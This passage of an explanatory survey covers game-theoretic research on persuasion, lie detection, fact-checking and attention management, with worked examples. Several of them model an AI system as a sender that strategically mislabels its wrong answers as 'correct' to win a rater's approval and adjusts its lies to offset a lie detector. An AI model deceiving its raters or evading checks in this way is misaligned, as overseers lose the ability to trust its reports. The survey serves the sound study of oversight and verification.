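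This last result depends heavily on the receiver knowing the policy, since she has to understand that "quality 0" is good news. The vague statement requires no such code, so it is the more realistic way for a sender to get around a lie detector.

Adding actions has a different effect from adding states. When the detector flags a claim of "correct", the receiver becomes certain that the answer is wrong. With two actions this doesn't hurt the sender, because its best policy already left her certain about the wrong answers it gave up. With more actions, the sender may prefer bad news that leaves her some hope, so that she takes a middling action instead of the worst one. A flag then lowers her posterior more than the sender wants. Min and Ederer find that a weak detector leaves the sender's payoff unchanged only if the prior is sufficiently low or high. For priors in between, even the weakest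 detector hurts the sender.

The model also allows for false alarms, and a weak detector that occasionally raises them hurts the sender without helping the receiver. Suppose the detector catches 25% of false labels but also flags 5% of true ones. In the two-state example, the sender then labels 127 wrong answers "correct". The detector flags 32 of these and 5 correct answers, so the receiver approves 95 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Approvals fall from 200 to 190, but the receiver still gets 200 decisions right because she rejects five more correct answers and five more wrong ones.

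A device that confirms true labels instead of flagging false ones gives both sides the same payoffs as a lie detector, because the sender reverses its labels. When the device is weak, the sender labels every correct answer "incorrect", so that a confirmation can only expose a wrong answer. A device that both confirms true labels and flags false ones reveals the state whichever label the sender uses, and the sender cannot offset that by lying more.

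A similar result holds when the receiver would approve everything if she heard nothing. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct. The sender would like to stay silent, but in this model it must label each answer, and a false label may get flagged. It does best by labeling every answer "incorrect", because then a flag can only reveal that an answer is correct. She still approves the unflagged answers as long as the detection rate is at most one third. Above that rate, the sender can't keep her from learning something useful, so she gains.

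### A sender that sometimes breaks its rule

All of these results assume the sender follows its announced policy. Min and Ederer instead let the policy bind only with some probability, which both parties know. When it does not bind, the sender sees the answer and picks any label it likes. The receiver cannot tell whether the policy was binding.

The sender needs only moderate commitment to cancel out better detection. In the example with 300 answers and no detector, the sender has to label half of its wrong answers "incorrect" to keep "correct" believable. It labels them that way only when its policy binds, so the policy must bind at least half the time. With a detector, the sender has to hold back fewer lies, so less commitment is enough. At a detection rate of 0.25, the policy has to bind only a third of the time. A sender whose policy binds at least half the time can therefore cancel out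 any detector below the critical rate.

The false "incorrect" labels above the critical rate depend more on commitment. By Min and Ederer's formulas, they appear in this example only if the policy binds the sender at least 93% of the time. When the policy doesn't bind, the sender would give every wrong answer the safe label "incorrect", and if too many wrong answers carried that label, it would no longer persuade the receiver. With less commitment, the sender therefore labels everything "correct". At a detection rate of 0.75, the receiver then gets 250 decisions right instead of 240. Min and Ederer prove more generally that the receiver never gains when the sender becomes better able to commit.

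Better detection can hurt the receiver when commitment is weak. Suppose the sender's announced policy binds a third of the time and the detection rate is 0.2. If an unflagged "correct" were enough for approval, the sender would put that label on every wrong answer whenever it had a free choice. Even if the announced policy were honest, at least 133 of the 200 wrong answers would carry the label, and the detector would miss 107 of them. With 100 correct answers also in the unflagged group, the receiver's posterior that an answer in it is correct would be 0.48, so she would reject the whole group.

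The label "correct" cannot persuade the receiver, so the sender can win approval only when the detector flags a false "incorrect", since the flag proves that the answer is correct. The sender therefore labels all 100 correct answers "incorrect". At a rate of 0.2, the detector flags 20 of them. The receiver approves only those 20 and gets 220 decisions right.

As the detection rate approaches 0.25, the number of decisions the receiver gets right rises to 225. At 0.25, the detector misses 100 of the 133 false labels, which is just few enough for "correct" to persuade her. Approvals jump from 25 to 200, half of them wrong, so she gets only 200 decisions right and her accuracy drops from 75% to 67%. It stays there until the detection rate passes 0.5, and returns to 75% only at 0.625.

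The drop follows correctly from the model, but it depends on odd behaviour below 0.25, where the sender mislabels its correct answers in the hope that the detector will expose it. If the sender labelled every answer "correct" at those low rates, the receiver would reject them all and get 200 decisions right. Better detection would then neither help nor hurt her at 0.25.

### Senders that choose each message freely

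In the two-state game, a sender with no commitment labels every wrong answer "correct" whenever that label wins approval, so it cannot respond to a better detector by lying more. Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk, because sending a message carries no direct penalty and binds nobody. In several cheap-talk models, detection reduces lying or helps the receiver learn more.

Dziuda and Salas (2018), in *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, study a sender whose state is a number between 0 and 1 and who wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible. A detector catches lies with a fixed probability. As Sadakane and Tam (2022) summarize the outcome in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, senders with a low state claim to have a high one, and everyone else tells the truth. If a sender with a middling state exaggerated and was caught, the receiver would assume its state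 was low. Telling the truth gets that sender a middling action, so it has something to lose by lying, unlike a sender with a wrong answer in the two-state game.

Levkun (2022) writes in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* that better detection always increases the information transmitted in Dziuda and Salas's model. This conclusion depends on restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. Without those restrictions, as Min and Ederer point out, the game has many equilibria, which makes it hard to say what better detection does.

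In Balbuzanov's *Lies and Consequences* (2019), the sender and receiver have some interests in common, because the sender wants an action somewhat higher than the receiver does but not the highest possible one. Sadakane and Tam report that if this bias is small enough and the detection probability is intermediate, there are equilibria in which the sender reveals the state completely. Levkun explains that the receiver can fit the punishment to the message she has caught as a lie. This result doesn't carry over to a sender that wants approval whatever the truth is. Balbuzanov shows only that such equilibria exist and does not examine how lying changes as detection improves.

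In these two models, the detector works at a fixed rate whether or not it is worth using. Sadakane and Tam instead let the receiver decide, after hearing a claim, whether to pay for an inspection that reveals whether the claim is true. Neither side can commit in advance. The receiver's loss is the square of the difference between her action and the state, so her best action equals her expected value of the state.

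In one of their examples, the state is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an inspection costs about 0.087. Senders who see a state above 0.5 truthfully claim that it is "at least 0.5", and those who see one below 0.25 falsely claim the same. Senders who see a state between 0.25 and 0.5 honestly say so, and the receiver takes an action of 0.375 without inspecting. After the high claim, she takes an action of 0.54 if she doesn't inspect, 0.75 if an inspection confirms the claim, and 0.125 if it exposes a lie. If the sender cares only about the average action, the receiver must inspect 40% of the high claims. A liar then gets an average action of 0.375, the same as the honest senders in the middle.

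After the high claim, what the receiver can learn from an inspection is worth exactly what it costs, so she would do equally well if she never inspected while the senders behaved in the same way. She gains only because the risk of inspection deters the senders in the middle from joining the liars. In the example, her average loss falls by only 6%, from 0.083 to 0.078, but it falls even though an inspection costs more than perfect knowledge of the state would be worth to her at the start. Sadakane and Tam prove that the whole gain also comes from deterrence in the best equilibrium for the receiver.

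Some lying has to continue for this to work. If every claim were true, the receiver would have no reason to inspect, and everyone would then lie. She also has to actually inspect some of the time, whereas the option to check was enough against a committed sender. For the same reason, inspections cannot help her if she trusts the sender too much to begin with. At an inspection cost of 0.09, they can help only if she expects a state below 0.9 before hearing anything.

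Sadakane and Tam also find that lie detection is better for the receiver than an inspection that reveals the state at the same cost. A sender with a state of 0.4 who is caught lying is treated as one of the liars and receives 0.125. If the inspection revealed the state, the sender would receive 0.4, so it might as well exaggerate and hope to avoid inspection. With a committed sender in the two-state game, revealing the state can be better for the receiver, because the sender can offset a weak lie detector but not a device that sometimes reveals the state. The better check for the receiver therefore depends on whether the sender can commit and on what the sender loses by getting caught.

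Levkun goes back to two states and adds a fact-checker who commits in advance to how often it will check each claim. A check sometimes fails, but otherwise it reveals whether the claim is true. In the example with 100 correct answers out of 300, suppose the fact-checker successfully checks 60% of claims. Without the fact-checker, the sender claims that every answer is correct, so the receiver rejects everything. With the fact-checker, she approves the 60 correct answers that the checks confirm and rejects the rest, so she gets 260 decisions right.

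So the sender gains from checks as well, which is the reverse of Min and Ederer's result. As detection becomes perfect, a committed sender's approvals fall from 200 towards 100, while those of Levkun's sender rise from zero towards 100. But Levkun's sender keeps claiming that wrong answers are correct, because it has nothing to lose, and stops only if checks never fail.

If the receiver is already inclined to approve, checks can hurt the sender. When 60% of the answers are correct and the fact-checker successfully checks 60% of claims, approvals can fall from 100% to 76%, and right decisions can rise from 60% to 84%. But in another equilibrium, the sender makes no claim about any answer, so the fact-checker has nothing to check and the receiver approves everything, as she did before. Silence protects this sender in the same way that being vague protects the sender in Min and Ederer's paper.

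Levkun finds that the fact-checker should check everything if a check costs less than some threshold, and nothing if it costs more. The benefit and the cost both grow in proportion to how often it checks, so checking only some claims is never better than checking all or none. A sceptical receiver approves only confirmed claims, so a fact-checker that merely wants approvals may be willing to pay for more expensive checks than one that shares her interests. When checks are moderately expensive, adding a second fact-checker can make things worse because each leaves some of the checking to the other.

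Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that a more accurate lie detector can lead to more lying or less. In their model, a sender tells the receiver whether its type is high or low, and a detector with some false alarms tests the message. When the detector catches few lies, making it more accurate leads the low type to lie more often, which they attribute to a persuasive effect. Once it catches many, improving it further leads the low type to lie less.

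They also find that, for any given share of lies caught, the designer of such a detector wants as few false alarms as possible. But catching more lies brings more false alarms, so the best detector does not catch as many lies as it could. Improving a platform's underlying classifier may even reduce the share of disinformation that the best detector flags.

The evidence from politics does not settle whether detection leads to more lying or less. Min and Ederer point to Donald Trump, who made over 20,000 false or misleading claims as president, at a rate that rose as attention from fact-checkers increased. Much else changed in those years, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of detection. They also cite Nyhan and colleagues (2020), who found that fact-checks barely changed people's opinions of candidates or how they meant to vote. But that study measured how people react to claims already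 made, so it cannot show whether politicians lie more when someone is checking. Levkun cites Nyhan and Reifler (2015), who studied politicians themselves and found that fact-checking may discourage false claims. Unlike Min and Ederer's sender, a politician who gets caught may lose votes or standing, which is a reason to lie less. A laboratory test, described later, can remove these risks to reputation.

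## When cheaper checking leaves the receiver worse off

If the sender kept showing the receiver the same evidence, cheaper checks could not hurt her, because she could check as often as before and pay less. So if she ends up worse off, the sender must have started showing her less, and the evidence she lost must have been worth more to her than what she saved on fees.

A committed sender with free evidence usually responds to cheaper checks of the answer itself by making its labels more reliable, so that the receiver has no reason to check. But it may show her less if it has to pay for its evidence, if she has more than two actions, or if the only check she can buy is a test of fixed accuracy. In all these cases the sender keeps to its announced policy, unlike the weakly committed sender that made better lie detection harmful. (Cheaper attention can also backfire, as Wei found, but by a different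 route.)

### When the sender pays for its evidence

Evidence often costs the sender something. A drug company, for example, has to run a trial before it can publish results. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the sender pays κ times the variance of the posteriors its policy produces. At a prior of 0.3, this variance is 0.06 for the 60% policy, 0.21 for full disclosure, and zero if the sender shows nothing.

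A receiver loses 1 if she decides wrongly, and she can pay a private fee to learn the state. Fees are spread evenly across receivers from 0 to 1/r, where r is at most 2. The average fee is 1/(2r), so a higher r means cheaper checks. The sender's payoff is the share of receivers who approve, minus what it spends on evidence.

A check can reverse an approval or a rejection. Suppose that, without checking, every receiver approves an answer if the posterior probability μ that it is correct is at least 0.5. When μ is below 0.5, a receiver who rejects without checking is wrong with probability μ, so a share rμ of receivers check. A fraction μ of them find that the answer is correct and approve it, so the approval rate is rμ². When μ is 0.5 or more, a share r(1 − μ) check and a fraction 1 − μ of them find that the answer is wrong, so the approval rate is 1 − r(1 − μ)². Cheaper checks raise r, which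 brings the sender more approvals when μ is below 0.5 and fewer when it is 0.5 or more.

Suppose the prior is 0.3, κ is 2.4 and r is 1.4, which makes the average fee 0.36. The sender does best with the 60% policy. After the label "correct", 70% of receivers check and half of those find that the answer is wrong, so 65% approve. Receivers approve 39% of all answers. If the sender showed nothing, 42% of receivers would check and only 12.6% would approve. The evidence therefore raises approval by 26.4 points, well above its cost of 0.144, or 14.4 points.

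If every fee falls by 30%, r rises to 2. All receivers then check after "correct", so the approval rate with the evidence drops to 30%. Without the evidence, 60% of receivers check and approval rises to 18%. The evidence now adds only 12 points of approval and still costs 14.4, so the sender stops providing it.

The table compares the two situations, with a middle column for a sender that keeps its old policy after fees fall. The figures are computed from Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, in the limit where all thresholds approach 0.5.

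| | Before (r = 1.4) | Cheaper checks, same evidence (r = 2) | Cheaper checks, sender's best response (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who check | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| End up certain the answer is correct | 21% | 30% | 18% |
| End up certain it is wrong | 61% | 70% | 42% |
| Wrong decisions | 9% | 0% | 12% |
| Receiver's spending on checks | 0.105 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Receiver's total loss | 0.195 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
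| Sender's payoff | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.18 |

Cheaper checks would cut the receiver's loss from 0.195 to 0.15 if the sender kept the old labels. But the sender changes them, and the receiver's loss rises to 0.21. Receivers check equally often in the last two columns, but with the old labels they knew which answers to check. Forty answers in 100 were labeled "incorrect", and that label was always right, so nobody had to check them.

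For example, a receiver whose fee falls from 0.1 to 0.07 can end up paying more in total. Before the change, she checked only the 60 answers in 100 labelled "correct", at a total cost of 6. Afterwards she has no labels to go by, so she checks all 100, at a total cost of 7. She makes no mistakes in either case, but she now does work that the sender used to do. Receivers with higher fees check only if the fee is below 0.3, which is their chance of being wrong if they reject. The rest reject without checking.

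Receivers also end up less informed in Blackwell's sense, so the loss doesn't depend on how one weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections. The sender's payoff falls too, from 0.246 to 0.18, so both sides would prefer the higher fees in this example.

Falling fees harm the receiver only late in the decline. By the same formulas, the sender keeps the 60% policy until the average fee reaches 0.31, and the receiver's loss shrinks to 0.179 as the average approaches 0.30. Over the next few hundredths the sender provides less and less evidence, and at an average fee of 0.25 it provides none. The model stops at r = 2, where the highest fee is still 0.5, so it does not cover free checks, which would leave the receiver with no loss.

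Cheaper checking doesn't leave the receiver worse off if the sender's evidence is cheap enough. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that when κ is below 2 and all receivers share a threshold of 0.5, the sender never shows less as checks get cheaper. At κ = 1, the same fall in fees leads the sender to make "correct" more reliable, raising the posterior from 0.5 to 0.58, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.195 to 0.127. Requiring the sender to keep supplying the old evidence would also prevent the harm, but the sender would get 0.156 instead of 0.18.

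### Less evidence without harm

When evidence is much more expensive, the sender can gain from cheaper checks. With the prior still at 0.3 and κ at 8, raising r from 1.2 to 1.4 lowers the average fee from 0.42 to 0.36. Proving an answer wrong now costs the sender too much, so even its worse message leaves some chance that the answer is right. As fees fall, the posterior after the worse message rises from 0.26 to 0.29, the posterior after the better message stays at 0.5, and the share of answers that get the better message drops from 18% to 6%.

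The approval rate falls from 18.8% to 14.8%, but the sender's spending on evidence falls from 0.068 to 0.021. The sender's payoff, computed from the same formulas, therefore rises from about 0.120 to 0.127. Correct answers that receivers approve after bad news rise from 6.6% to 10.8% of all answers, and the sender spends nothing on those approvals.

This gain to the sender reverses Matysková and Montes's finding that a sender with free evidence never gains when checks get cheaper. The sender doesn't gain in every case where it withdraws evidence, because it also gives up some favourable messages. At a prior of 0.3, Lukyanov and Safaryan's condition for a gain is that the bad news leaves a posterior above 0.25. With κ = 8, this happens once r exceeds 1.14.

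Receivers also gain. Their total loss falls from 0.241 to 0.235 even though the sender tells them less, because they were learning so little from the sender that the lower fees outweigh the lost information. So a sender that discloses less when checks get cheaper isn't necessarily hurting anyone. In this region the approval rate is also well below the 30% that informed receivers would approve, and most of the receivers' mistakes are rejections of correct answers.

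### Receivers with different standards

These calculations assume that every receiver approves at the same posterior threshold. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that cheaper checks can still hurt every receiver, on average over her possible fees, if the thresholds vary smoothly within a narrow enough band around an average of 0.5, whatever the exact shape of their distribution. They also show that the sender can still gain by disclosing less if the thresholds are spread evenly across such a band.

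A wide spread of thresholds can remove the effect. Suppose thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1. At a posterior of 0.3, 30% of receivers would approve without checking and 70% would reject. Checks turn some approvals into rejections and some rejections into approvals, and with this distribution the two changes cancel exactly, so the approval rate equals the posterior at any level of fees. Since posteriors average to the prior, no evidence can raise the sender's average approval rate, and the sender shows none if evidence costs anything. The sender then has no evidence to withdraw when fees fall, so receivers can only gain.

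Between these extremes, cheaper checks can lead the sender to disclose more or less. Lukyanov and Safaryan solve the case where receivers' thresholds follow a hump-shaped distribution, most common near 0.5 and rarer towards 0 and 1. When κ = 1, cheaper checks never reduce disclosure if receivers have a common threshold. But with the hump-shaped distribution and a prior of 0.3, the posterior after the sender's better message falls from 0.50 when nobody can check to 0.42 when r is 1 and 0.35 when r is 2, and the sender gains throughout. The other message always proves the answer wrong.

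The sender's response depends on both the cost of evidence and how much receivers' standards differ. The proof that cheaper checks make everyone worse off applies only to receivers whose standards are nearly the same.

Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider helping receivers by letting one receiver's findings reach the others. A receiver can then benefit from checks she hasn't paid for, so she checks less herself. When the prior is low and findings rarely spread, wider sharing can lead the sender to disclose more in cases where lower fees would lead it to disclose less. The sender gains from both changes.

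Sharing what they find can leave receivers less informed but better off. Suppose there are two receivers with hump-shaped thresholds, a prior of 0.49, r = 2, and evidence so expensive that the sender never provides any. Without sharing, each receiver checks 62% of the time. If each sees what the other finds, each checks only 38% of the time, and the chance that a receiver learns the truth falls from 62.5% to 62.1%. But the receivers spend less than half as much on checks, and that saving far outweighs the small loss of information.

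If each finding has a fixed chance of reaching everybody, the sender discloses nothing once the audience is large enough. Receivers still learn almost everything at almost no cost, because someone nearly always has a fee close to zero. Lukyanov and Safaryan caution that the result can change if even the lowest fee is well above zero or if findings reach only a few people.

### A cautious sender and an extreme receiver

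Cheaper checking can also hurt the receiver when the sender's evidence is free, if the receiver has more than two actions. Matysková and Montes give an example with two equally likely states, −1 and 1, and five actions, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between her action and twice the state. The sender's loss is the squared distance between that action and the state itself. Both want the action to have the same sign as the state, but when the receiver is sure of the state she chooses 2 or −2, and the sender would prefer 1 or −1. A cautious adviser has the same problem with a client who bets heavily on anything she feels certain about.

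If the receiver cannot check, she chooses action 1 when her posterior on state 1 is between 0.625 and 0.875. The sender moves her posterior to either 0.125 or 0.875, telling her as much as it can about the direction without leading her to choose an extreme action.

At 0.875, however, she is indifferent between actions 1 and 2. If she can buy evidence at an entropy cost, she will buy some at this belief, and it will sometimes lead her to choose action 2. To prevent this, the sender has to leave her less certain, at a posterior where action 1 is clearly better than action 2. The lower the cost of evidence, the further this posterior has to be from 0.875.

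The table follows from Matysková and Montes's formulas. A receiver with no information at all would choose action 0 and lose 4.

| Price of information λ | Posteriors on state 1 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking possible | 0.125 and 0.875 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.156 and 0.844 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.173 and 0.827 | 2.38 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.208 and 0.792 | 2.67 | 0.83 |
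| Below 5.997 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The receiver does not check in any row, so her losses come entirely from her actions. As λ falls towards 6, her loss rises by a third because the sender tells her less and she does not make up for it by checking.

Just below 6, her loss drops to zero. Evidence is now so cheap that whenever she looks for any, she gets enough to justify an extreme action. She would no longer settle for action 1 or −1 at any posterior without looking further. The sender can't keep her moderate, so it tells her the state to at least make sure that she takes the right extreme action.

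A rater who approves or rejects hesitates around a posterior of 0.5. The sender wants her posterior above that, so cheaper checking leads it to give her better evidence. The extreme receiver also hesitates at a higher posterior, above which she no longer takes the action the sender wants, so the sender has to keep her posterior below that point.

With two actions there is no such point, and under the conditions of Matysková and Montes's theorem for two states and two actions, cheaper checking doesn't leave the receiver worse off. They report that it can with three actions, even if the sender ranks the actions the same way in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rater who can also send an answer back for revision, though cheaper checks won't necessarily hurt her.

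The paradox also disappears in the five-action example if the two parties swap preferences. The receiver then goes no further than 1 or −1 even when she is certain, while the sender would prefer 2 or −2. Because she never goes further than the sender wants, the sender gains nothing by keeping her in doubt and reveals everything at every λ. With the original preferences, a receiver facing a λ of 6 or more would gain from giving up her outside sources altogether, provided the sender knew she had done so. She would gain even more if she could get λ below 6.

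### A test of fixed accuracy

Even with two states, two actions and a sender whose evidence is free, cheaper checking can hurt a receiver who can buy only one kind of test. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, study certifiers who decide partly on what applicants disclose and partly on their own tests. They find that a certifier who can't commit to how much she will test may get less disclosure, so she may prefer to bind herself to a more expensive or less accurate testing technology.

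Matysková and Montes independently worked out a similar example, and its formulas apply to the test described earlier, which gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the fee is 0.07. The receiver would run the test at any posterior from 0.27 to 0.73. The sender can keep her from testing by making the label "correct" reliable enough to raise her posterior to 0.73, which gets it approval 41.1% of the time. Relying on the test would get it approval 40.4% of the time, so it chooses the reliable label. She then makes the right decision 89% of the time without paying the fee.

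As in the earlier example, a fee of 0.05 leads the sender to rely on the test instead, and nine tenths of the answers leave the receiver with a posterior of 0.25. She tests those answers and gets only 79.5% of all decisions right. After fees, her payoff is 0.75 instead of 0.889.

The other rows of the table, computed the same way, show that making the test free or more accurate does not necessarily help the receiver.

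| Test | Answers tested | Right decisions | Receiver's payoff net of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, fee 0.07 | none | 89% | 0.889 |
| 80% accurate, fee 0.05 | 90% | 79.5% | 0.750 |
| 80% accurate, fee close to zero | 83% | 80% | 0.800 |
| 75% accurate, fee 0.05 | none | 87% | 0.871 |

The sender switches policy when the fee drops below about 0.064. A receiver who could choose the fee would set it just above that threshold. Any fee between the threshold and 0.2 leaves her better off than a free test would. At a fee of 0.05, she would also prefer the 75% test to the 80% one, because the weaker test isn't useful enough to the sender for him to switch.

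Her payoff drops suddenly because the two policies are almost equally good for the sender but very different for her. At a posterior of 0.25, the test is worth exactly its fee, so she would do no worse by rejecting those answers untested. At a posterior of 0.75, she would do no worse by testing the answers she approves unchecked. The sender's evidence is therefore worth nothing to her, since she would get the same payoff of 0.75 if it showed her nothing and she tested every answer.

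This effect disappears if the receiver can choose evidence flexibly at a uniformly posterior-separable cost, because the receiver could then keep investigating after a favourable verdict. Matysková and Montes point out that their paradox has a different cause, since it requires more than two actions but does not require rigid evidence.

Commitment also removes this harm in the example. Suppose the fee is 0.05 and the receiver commits to rejecting, without testing, any answer that is more likely wrong than right. The sender can no longer use the test to win approval for weak answers. Its best response is to make "correct" reliable enough to give her a posterior of 0.75, so she gets 90% of decisions right and pays no fees. Without commitment the rule would fail, because she would want to run the test at any posterior between 0.25 and 0.5. The 2019 working paper version of *Testing, Disclosure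 and Approval* likewise concludes that simple testing rules, fixed in advance, can improve welfare.

The receiver may also be able to design the test. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) let her choose among tests with a limited number of possible results, and the sender sees her choice before deciding whether to disclose. Her best test has some randomness in its results, which makes it less informative but gets the sender to disclose more. If she cared only about how much the test revealed, she would choose one whose result was fully determined by the state.

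## When a well-meaning sender should withhold information

The senders so far have withheld evidence to win approval or to save money. A sender that wants only a good decision, and whose evidence is free, may still have reason to withhold some of it, because the receiver may not take in everything it shows her. In 1971, Herbert Simon treated attention as the scarce resource where information is plentiful, and called for systems that would filter information before it reached people.

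Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, ask when a well-meaning sender should withhold information. In their model, the sender commits to an evidence policy, and the receiver then decides how much of the evidence to take in. Ignoring any part of it takes no effort, and the effort of absorbing the rest depends on how far her beliefs move from the prior. The sender cares only about the quality of her decision, not her effort, much as a teacher might care about a student's exam results but not the hours spent studying.

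### Why one issue is a special case

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full disclosure is always best for the sender, whatever decision the receiver faces and whatever her preferences, if and only if there is a single issue, meaning a state with exactly two possible values. Wei's dissertation, *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, notes that full information is best with two states even though the receiver will typically not pay full attention.

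Suppose half of an AI system's answers are correct, and a rater earns 1 for each right decision and has an entropy cost of attention with λ = 1. If the sender reveals which answers are correct, the rater pays attention until her posterior probability that an answer is correct is 0.73 or 0.27, and she decides correctly 73% of the time. Now suppose the sender identifies only a third of the correct answers and leaves the rest unmarked, so that an unmarked answer has a 40% chance of being correct. The rater's posterior can no longer fall below 0.40. She also stops at 0.71 instead of 0.73 when the news is good, so she does not compensate by studying it harder, and she decides correctly only 63% of the time.

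Posteriors must average to the prior, so if the receiver pushed the higher posterior further up, she would reach it less often and be left with the weak bad news more often. With two states, beliefs lie on a line, and whatever information the sender withholds, the receiver's belief ends up no further out in either direction than it would have if she had been left to herself.

With three or more states, the receiver also chooses which differences between states to learn about, and she may choose badly from the sender's point of view. The theorem is that withholding helps in some such problems, not in all of them. "Issue" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in everyday speech. For example, a single exam question whose answer may be true, false or uncertain has more than one issue. An AI answer that is either correct or incorrect is a single issue only if the rater's effort depends only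 on how sure she becomes of the verdict. If her effort also depends on what she learns about the error's location, the model needs a state for each possible location, and full disclosure may no longer be best.

### Taking easy evidence away from a juror

*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) gives an example in which removing one piece of evidence moves a juror's attention to a better one. The juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. At first she considers every speed between 0 and 100 equally likely, and she loses 100 if she rules wrongly. Examining an easy piece of evidence takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5 and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. Examining a hard piece takes effort equivalent to a loss of 35 and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

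| Evidence the juror studies | Wrong rulings | Average loss from wrong rulings | Effort | Juror's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Easy only | 30% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Hard only | 10% | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the juror is given both pieces of evidence, she studies only the easy one. The judge cares about the ruling and would like her to study both, but he cannot make her. If he excludes the easy piece, she chooses to study the hard one rather than nothing, and wrong rulings fall from 30% to 10%.

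Although the ruling is yes or no, the juror spends effort learning about particular ranges of speed, so the theorem for two states does not cover her. The argument does not assume that she is irrational, since she draws the right conclusion from whatever she studies. This differs from the usual justification for letting American judges exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, which is that juries draw the wrong conclusions from certain kinds of evidence.

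Excluding the easy piece of evidence works here only if the effort of studying the hard piece is between 30 and 40. Below 30, the juror would study both pieces anyway. Above 40, she would respond to the exclusion by studying nothing, and she would be wrong half the time. Lester and colleagues find more generally that a judge may exclude more evidence when the jury is more competent. In this example, the judge should allow the easy piece for a juror whose effort would be 45 but exclude it for one whose effort would be 39. The second juror makes better rulings, but her total loss, including effort, is 49, compared with 35 for the first. She is worse off because the hard evidence is easier for her to study, even though the judge has no stake in the verdict.

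The judge also has to know what other evidence the juror could examine and how hard she would find it to examine. Lester and colleagues therefore favour giving judges broad discretion rather than general rules about which evidence to exclude.

### Policies that hold the receiver's full attention

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020; published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022) shows how best to withhold information when the sender can choose any disclosure policy, rather than only include or leave out fixed pieces of evidence. The receiver chooses a number a, and her loss is the squared difference between a and the state. Her attention cost is κ times the average squared distance between her posterior and her prior, where the squared distance between two beliefs is the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities.

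By the same kind of argument that Matysková and Montes used to rule out checking, the sender needs to consider only policies that she willingly attends to in full. A policy without superfluous messages passes this test if, for every two messages that lead to neighbouring actions a and a′ and leave her with posteriors ν and ν′,

|a′ − a| ≥ √κ · ‖ν′ − ν‖.

The left side is how much her action differs between the two messages, and the right side measures the effort of telling them apart. If she stopped telling them apart, her expected loss would rise in proportion to the square of the left side, and her effort would fall in proportion to the square of the right side. How often the messages occur affects both equally, so it drops out of the comparison. She gains from a more complicated way of ignoring information only if she also gains from merging two neighbouring messages.

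### From downplaying to exaggerating

In the main example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam on which each correct answer is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number from −1 to 1, and her score falls with the squared error. The teacher wants her to score as high as possible.

If the teacher explains everything, telling "true" from "false" changes the student's response by 2, while telling "true" from "uncertain" changes it by only 1. The squared distance between beliefs is 2 in both cases. A distinction is worth the effort if the squared change in response is at least κ times this squared distance. Telling "true" from "false" is therefore worth it if 4 ≥ 2κ, or κ ≤ 2, while telling "true" from "uncertain" is worth it only if 1 ≥ 2κ, or κ ≤ 1/2.

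Suppose the three answers are equally likely. Under full disclosure with κ between 1/2 and 2, the model implies that the student learns nothing about which questions are uncertain. She always tells true from false, but treats each uncertain question as true or false at random, and answers 2/3 or −2/3. Her average squared error is 0.22.

The teacher can do better in two ways. One is to downplay, presenting some true and false questions as uncertain. At κ = 0.8, the best policy does this with 21% of them. The student still answers 0 after "uncertain", so the message changes her response as much as before, but her posterior is less extreme and takes less effort to reach. The squared distance between that posterior and certainty that the answer is true falls from 2 to 1.25. Since 0.8 × 1.25 is exactly 1, she is just willing to pay full attention.

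The other is to exaggerate by presenting uncertain questions as true or as false. If the teacher presents all of them as true, the student learns something about uncertainty while telling true from false, which she wants to do anyway. The label "false" is then always correct, and she answers 1/2 after "true".

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, as κ rises, the best policy changes from full disclosure to downplaying, then to exaggeration, and finally to no information. The first change always comes at κ = 1/2 and the last at κ = 2. The point where downplaying gives way to exaggeration depends on the prior, and is κ = 0.86 when the three answers are equally likely. The table shows results computed from the model for that prior. The total loss is the student's squared error plus her attention cost.

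| κ | Teacher's best policy | Squared error, best policy | Squared error, full disclosure | Student's total loss, best policy | Student's total loss, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | Present 14% of true and false questions as uncertain | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | Present 21% of true and false questions as uncertain | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
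| 1.0 | Present every uncertain question as true | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 | Present 79% of uncertain questions as true, the rest as false | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Above 2 | No information | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The teacher's policy changes abruptly when the attention cost reaches 0.86. Just below that level, the teacher downplays, presenting a quarter of the true and false questions as uncertain, and the student is off by a full point on one question in six. Just above it, the teacher exaggerates, and the student is off by half a point on two questions in three. The average squared error is 1/6 in both cases. As the attention cost rises, downplaying leads to large mistakes too often.

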